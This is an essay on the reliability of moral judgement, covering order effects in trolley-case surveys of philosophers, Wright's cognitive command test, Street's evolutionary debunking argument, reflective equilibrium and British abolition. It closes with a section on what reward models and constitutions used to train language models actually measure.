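Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave moral dilemmas to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. In "Switch", a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In "Push", the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man in front of the boxcar. Respondents rated each act on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad. The table, based on figures from Schwitzgebel (2011), shows how many gave both acts the same rating.

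| Respondents | Saw Switch first | Saw Push first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People outside universities | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD who work on ethics | 50% | 75% |

People who saw Push first tended to condemn it and then rate Switch almost as harshly, while those who saw Switch first tended to accept it but still condemned Push. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) argues that, in general, order changes verdicts only on acts that people normally accept, and only when those acts come right after one that people reject. Reading a thermometer too soon after moving it from a hot bath to a cool one is a similar mistake.

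We can calculate a minimum error rate from these figures without knowing which answers are correct. If the two groups of philosophers were otherwise alike, at least 19% would have answered differently had they seen the cases in the other order. The order can't affect whether the two acts are equally bad, so each of these people would be wrong in one of the two orders. Averaged over both orders, at least 9.5% of the answers are therefore wrong. The forum survey *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* points out that calling a factor morally irrelevant is itself a piece of moral theory, but hardly anyone would dispute that order is irrelevant.

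Schwitzgebel and Cushman found the same effect in a larger study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), which tested 497 philosophers and 921 other people with graduate degrees. The share who rated Push and Switch the same was 24% when Switch came first and 45% when Push did. Asking half of the respondents to think about other versions of the case, and making them wait fifteen seconds before answering each question, did not reduce the effect. Philosophers who claimed expertise or a stable opinion on these problems shifted as much as the rest. Wording also affected philosophers' answers, with 79% choosing the riskier of two rescue plans when the question mentioned how many people would die, compared with 32% when it mentioned how many would be saved.

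A more worrying result did not replicate. According to the doctrine of double effect, harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect, which would make Push worse than Switch. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62% of philosophers accepted the doctrine if they had seen Switch first, but only 46% if they had seen Push first. They seemed to choose principles to fit verdicts that the order of the cases had influenced. In the larger study the figures were 59% and 62%, so the order made no clear difference, though the questionnaire had also changed.

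Other biases vary in the same way. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five of them and found that the wording of risky choices affected both moral philosophers and laypeople. Describing an act as saving five people or as killing one had a significant effect only on laypeople. Earlier researchers had reported that people judge an act differently when they imagine themselves performing it, but this effect appeared in neither group.

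In *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, Rini objects that philosophers already know the boxcar cases, so those with settled views should remember their views. She suspects that the people who shifted had only fleeting reactions, which a careful philosopher wouldn't use as evidence. The larger study weakens this objection, since people who reported stable opinions shifted too. But in a comment on a post by Schwitzgebel (2015), Rini doubts those reports, because professionals may not like to call their own opinions unstable.

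Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood object that perception also shows order effects, and nobody gives up on perception. Schwitzgebel answers that it depends on how large and how common the effects are. It also matters whether anyone can correct them. Lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has just been in hot water, but a thermometer shows that the water isn't cold. Researchers can make moral verdicts more stable by averaging them over both orders, but they have no instrument to show which order gives the better verdict. This may be why training helps so little. Schmittat and Burgmer (2020), in *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise*, note that people are unlikely to become highly expert at anything without accurate feedback.

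### Cognitive command

Averaged over both orders, 63.5% of the philosophers in the first study rated the two acts the same and 36.5% didn't. If the question has one right answer for everyone, at least 36.5% of them were wrong. This minimum is much higher than the earlier one of 9.5% because it counts disagreements between people as well as inconsistency within one person.

In *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), the philosopher Crispin Wright turned a similar assumption into a test for realism, the view that a subject concerns facts that don't depend on us. He called the test cognitive command. According to the summary in Rumfitt's *Truth Wronged* (1995), a subject passes if we can know in advance that any disagreement about it must involve a cognitive shortcoming in at least one person, such as ignorance, inattention or prejudice. Wright makes an exception for vague cases, such as whether a man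 with thinning hair is bald.

Thermometers and cameras pass a version of this test. Wright (1995), in *Truth in Ethics*, points out that if two photographs of the same scene conflict, something must have gone wrong with a camera or with how someone used it. Taste seems to fail the test. Wright (2006), in *Intuitionism, Realism, Relativism and Rhubarb*, imagines that a colleague finds stewed rhubarb delicious while he finds it unpleasantly acidic. They disagree, but we don't feel that either of them has got anything wrong.

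Wright accepts that many moral disagreements come from confusion, ignorance or prejudice, but he doubts that all of them must. Suppose two doctors agree about a dying patient's pain, prognosis and wish to die. One thinks the patient's choice matters most, and the other thinks a doctor must never kill. Neither seems to have missed anything. Wright suspects that disputes about mercy killing, sexual morality, individual freedom and the moral status of animals can all persist even when no one is confused, ignorant or prejudiced. The safety researchers who compared research proposals disagreed in both ways. Some had misread a proposal, and others gave different weights to the same qualities.

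Realists can reply that one of the doctors does have a shortcoming, because he is insensitive to the importance of the patient's choice or of the ban on killing. But if being wrong counts as a shortcoming, every subject where claims can be true would pass the test, since anyone who denies a true claim is wrong. Wright (1994), in *Realism, Pure and Simple?*, lists this among the objections that Timothy Williamson raised against him. The test is informative only if we can find the fault without first deciding who is right, as we can find a crack in a thermometer without knowing the temperature. Wright (1998), in *Comrades against Quietism*, quotes Simon Blackburn, who doubts that anyone can do this neutrally for moral disagreements.

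Another reply is to reject the test. In *Basic Moral Certainties, Deep Disagreements, and Cognitive Command*, Bolek argues that the deepest disagreements concern basic certainties that reasoning can't settle, and that realists can accept this without finding a shortcoming on either side. This may rescue realism, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to correct moral errors, since an error could then exist without any shortcoming to reveal it.

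The realists' best reply is probably that science doesn't always pass either. Wright himself mentions the idea that scientists who start from different assumptions might follow the best methods without error and still reach incompatible theories. The two astronomers who gave different probabilities to rivals of Newton's theory were in this position for a while. But they could agree on observations that would count for or against each theory, such as whether the planets also seemed to speed up, while the two doctors know of no observation that would do this for them.

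Reichardt (2015), in *Disagreement, Cognitive Command, and the Indexicality of Moral Truth*, uses Wright's test against relativists, who think moral truth varies between cultures. He argues that they can't avoid the problem by treating disagreements between cultures as faultless, because they can't coherently separate these from disagreements within a culture.

### Independent checks and a shared ancestry

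Physical facts are easier to check than moral ones because they have many kinds of effects. In Wright's example, ice on a pond causes a passer-by to believe that the pond is frozen, but it also sends the goldfish to the bottom, makes someone slip and brings a thermometer on the surface to zero. Anyone who doubts the passer-by can look at the fish. Wright can't think of comparable effects for a moral obligation, which seems to affect the world only through people who are aware of it.

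Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, notes that we can't easily check one kind of moral intuition against another, the way we can check sight against touch, and that slavery seemed acceptable to many people for thousands of years. He thinks we can still correct intuitions by preferring a simple, systematic theory that agrees with most of them to a complicated one that agrees with all of them. For example, people feel more obliged to help when suffering is conspicuous, although they don't think conspicuousness matters morally. A theory that ignores conspicuousness therefore gives us a reason to distrust some of those feelings. This method can expose a bias that affects some cases more than others, but not one that affects all cases equally.

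If societies with different religions and economies reach the same moral verdict, a local prejudice is unlikely to explain it. But people from different cultures share an evolutionary history, so as instruments they may be less independent than they seem. By the formula for effective votes, even a very large number of judges is equivalent to little more than one independent judge if their errors are highly correlated.

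The philosopher Sharon Street turned this worry into an argument against moral realism in her 2006 paper *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. She argues that natural selection strongly influenced what humans value, because ancestors who cared for their children and returned favours left more descendants than those who didn't. Realists must say how this influence relates to moral facts that hold regardless of what anyone values. If there is no relation, selection could have led us to the truth only by a remarkable coincidence, like setting out for Bermuda, letting the wind and tides carry the boat, and arriving there.

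Realists could say instead that selection favoured people who could recognise moral truths. Street thinks this is a worse scientific explanation, because parents who care for their children leave more descendants whether or not they ought to care. Careful reflection does not remove the problem, since people can assess a value only by relying on other values, which selection also influenced. If she is right, worldwide agreement that parents should care for their children is weak evidence about independent moral facts.

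Peter Singer makes a more limited argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes. He thinks people recoil from Push because their ancestors often encountered violence at close quarters but never diverted boxcars. He argues that it can't matter morally whether a way of killing is ancient or modern, so we shouldn't give such reactions a central place in moral theory. But his claim about what matters is also a moral judgement, so he needs some moral judgements to be free of the distortion. Street's argument would cast doubt on those as well.

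David Enoch gave one of the strongest realist replies in 2010. He argued that if survival is at least somewhat good, then many of the things people value really are good, because selection led people to value what helped them survive. This would hold even if no ancestor ever perceived a moral truth. The usual objection is that Enoch's premise is itself a moral claim, which selection would have made us believe whether or not it was true. Realists can answer that nobody could defend eyesight without relying on some form of perception either. This is a good answer to someone who doubts every moral judgement at once, but it is less useful for finding particular errors. If selection also made everyone care too little about strangers, Enoch's reply would not reveal it.

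Street, a constructivist, concludes instead that what a person has reason to do depends on what follows from that person's own values. On this view, selection also shaped what we have reason to do when it shaped our values, so there is no coincidence to explain. People can still be wrong, for example if they value something because of a false belief or if their values conflict. But Street accepts that a perfectly consistent person who valued torture above everything else would be making no mistake. Her view makes moral knowledge much easier to explain, but it implies that some of the worst moral disagreements involve no error to correct.

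### Reflective equilibrium

Most moral philosophers try to correct judgements by comparing them with principles. John Rawls, an American political philosopher, called this method reflective equilibrium. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a person begins with considered judgements, which she makes when she is calm and well informed and has nothing to gain, and looks for principles that would explain them. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, she may revise either one, and she continues until they agree. In the wide version, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for them, and work in psychology, economics and other fields.

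Suppose a man in 1900 believes that everyone subject to a law should have a say in making it, but also that women shouldn't vote. He looks for a difference between men and women that would justify the exception. If he finds none, he may give up his judgement about women, even though similar judgements first led him to the principle. Epistemic iteration in science works in much the same way. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what they felt, then used thermometers to correct their sense of touch.

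Critics object that a person's judgements and principles can fit together and still be false. Someone firmly convinced that he ought to kill at random could find principles to match. Norman Daniels, who developed Rawls's method, proposed a partial safeguard. A background theory can support a principle only if it has some support besides the judgements that already favour the principle. This resembles the rule that an experiment tests a theory fairly if its assumptions don't depend on that theory. But a person's reasons for accepting the background theory often include other moral judgements, and the same upbringing may have distorted both sets of judgements.

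People can also reach different equilibria, and Rawls allowed that one person's result might depend on where she began or the course her reflection took. The order effects make this a practical concern, because a philosopher who considers Push before Switch may settle on different principles from one who considers Switch first. A philosopher who knows about the effect can try to correct for it, but she still has to decide which of her two reactions to trust.

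Wright thinks this kind of correction could be enough for moral truth. A moral claim could count as true if people can justify it and it stays justified however much more they learn and reflect. We could then say that slaveholders were wrong and that we needn't tolerate them, without supposing that moral facts exist apart from our standards. But if different cultures' standards never converge, a claim could stay justified in one culture but not in another.

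Scientists relied on more than coherence in thermometry. Laplace's caloric theory fitted air thermometers well, but physicists abandoned it after James Joule and others showed that mechanical work produces heat. Theories of heat also made surprising predictions that experimenters could test. In 1849 the engineer James Thomson used Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines to calculate that pressure should lower the freezing point of water by less than a hundredth of a degree for each atmosphere. His brother William, later Lord Kelvin, soon measured a drop close to the predicted size. Engineers also used theories of heat to build better engines, and a badly designed engine wastes fuel whatever its designer believes. Nobody has used reflective equilibrium to predict a measurement of this kind, so moral philosophers can't point to similar success as evidence that their equilibria are close to the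 truth.

### Abolition as an experiment

The nearest thing to an experiment in ethics may be a change in how people live. In his 1986 paper *Moral Realism*, the philosopher Peter Railton described how such changes could teach people about right and wrong. He starts by defining what is good for a person as what she would want for herself in her actual situation if she were fully informed and thinking clearly. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk will make him worse, so a fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids instead. If Lonnie happens to try them and feels better, he may start to want what is good for him without understanding why.

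Railton thinks societies can learn in a similar way. He defines what is morally right, roughly, as what people would rationally approve if they were fully informed and counted everyone's interests equally. A society that neglects some group's interests tends to suffer from discontent, resistance and the burden of repression. These pressures can push it, slowly and unevenly, toward taking the group into account.

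This feedback is real, but it is a biased instrument because it responds to how much trouble a group can cause as well as to how badly others treat the group. Workers can strike, but farm animals and people not yet born can't. A sufficiently repressive government may also face little resistance from people it treats terribly.

In the 2010s, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson used Britain's abolition of slavery as a case of moral learning. She argues that power distorts moral thinking. Slaveholders profited from slavery and seldom had to answer to the people they enslaved. Petitions, boycotts, testimony from former slaves and slave revolts forced many Britons to consider interests they had ignored. Anderson's account therefore meets Wright's test for this dispute. It identifies a fault in the slaveholders' thinking that we can recognise without first deciding that slavery is wrong, just as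 we would object to a judge ruling on a case in which he stood to lose a fortune and the other side couldn't speak.

Parliament passed the abolition act in 1833, and most of the people it covered became fully free in 1838. Contemporaries called emancipation an experiment. Defenders of slavery had predicted that freed people would be idle or violent. In fact, many in Jamaica left the plantations to farm small plots of their own, and the island's sugar production fell sharply. Planters called this a failure, but many of those who had left saw farming their own land as the purpose of being free.

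Both sides could accept the same facts and still disagree about whether emancipation had succeeded. The outcome refuted the prediction that freed people would not work for themselves, but it couldn't show that their freedom mattered more than sugar exports. A moral conclusion needs a further premise, such as that everyone's interests count equally, and that premise is itself a moral claim. Physicists need auxiliary assumptions too, but they can test a clock or a cable without assuming anything about the theory in dispute.

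Railton would reply that his account of rightness isn't an arbitrary extra premise. He proposes it as scientists proposed that water is H₂O, and we should accept it if it explains enough of what we already understand by "right". But a slaveholder could admit that slavery doesn't count everyone equally and still deny that everyone should count equally, and unrest on the plantations wouldn't prove him wrong.

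Still, few defenders of slavery relied on that denial alone. They also said that slaves were content, couldn't govern themselves and benefited from slavery. These are largely factual claims, and the evidence against them removed much of the support for slavery among people who already cared somewhat about the enslaved. Experience can therefore correct a moral view to the extent that the view rests on false beliefs about people, but it can't by itself correct someone who understands what others suffer and doesn't care.

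### What ratings and constitutions measure

Developers who train a language model on values usually fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers. In the common version, if the reward model scores answer A higher than answer B by d, it predicts that raters will prefer A with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−d))

If 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, a Bradley-Terry reward model fits their choices best when it scores A higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The other 30% may have misread A, or they may have understood it and have different values. The majority may also share a prejudice. The model learns the same 0.85 in each case because it is trained on the raters' choices and not their reasons, so its score measures how well an answer fits their verdicts.

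Some developers also write a constitution, a document of principles for the model, and have a language model judge answers by it. This can make verdicts more consistent and lets outsiders read the standard. The reward measures how well an answer fits the developers' principles, as the judge interprets them. If the developers were wrong about when to keep a secret, a policy that earns more reward will follow their mistake more closely.

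Developers could make these signals measure more than immediate approval. They could show raters the same pair of answers in both orders and with different wording, and give less weight to verdicts that change. They could ask raters to explain their disagreements, as the safety researchers did, and correct misreadings while recording differences in values separately. They could also collect evidence later, because a user may rate flattering advice highly and regret following it a month afterwards, much as Lonnie would regret the milk. And they could ask people who were affected by the advice but never saw the conversation.

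Each of these additions depends on a moral premise, such as that informed regret is a better guide than immediate pleasure, or that the people affected deserve a say. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that developers can't infer such premises from behaviour alone, so collecting more ratings wouldn't supply them. Given such premises, the reward could measure whether approval survives better information and other people's objections. A constructivist might say that moral truth consists in something close to this surviving approval, while a realist would treat the approval as fallible evidence of moral truth. One advantage of a constitution is that its writers can state their premises and other people can argue with them. A reward model fitted to ratings also relies on premises, about whose verdicts count and when, even if nobody has written them down.
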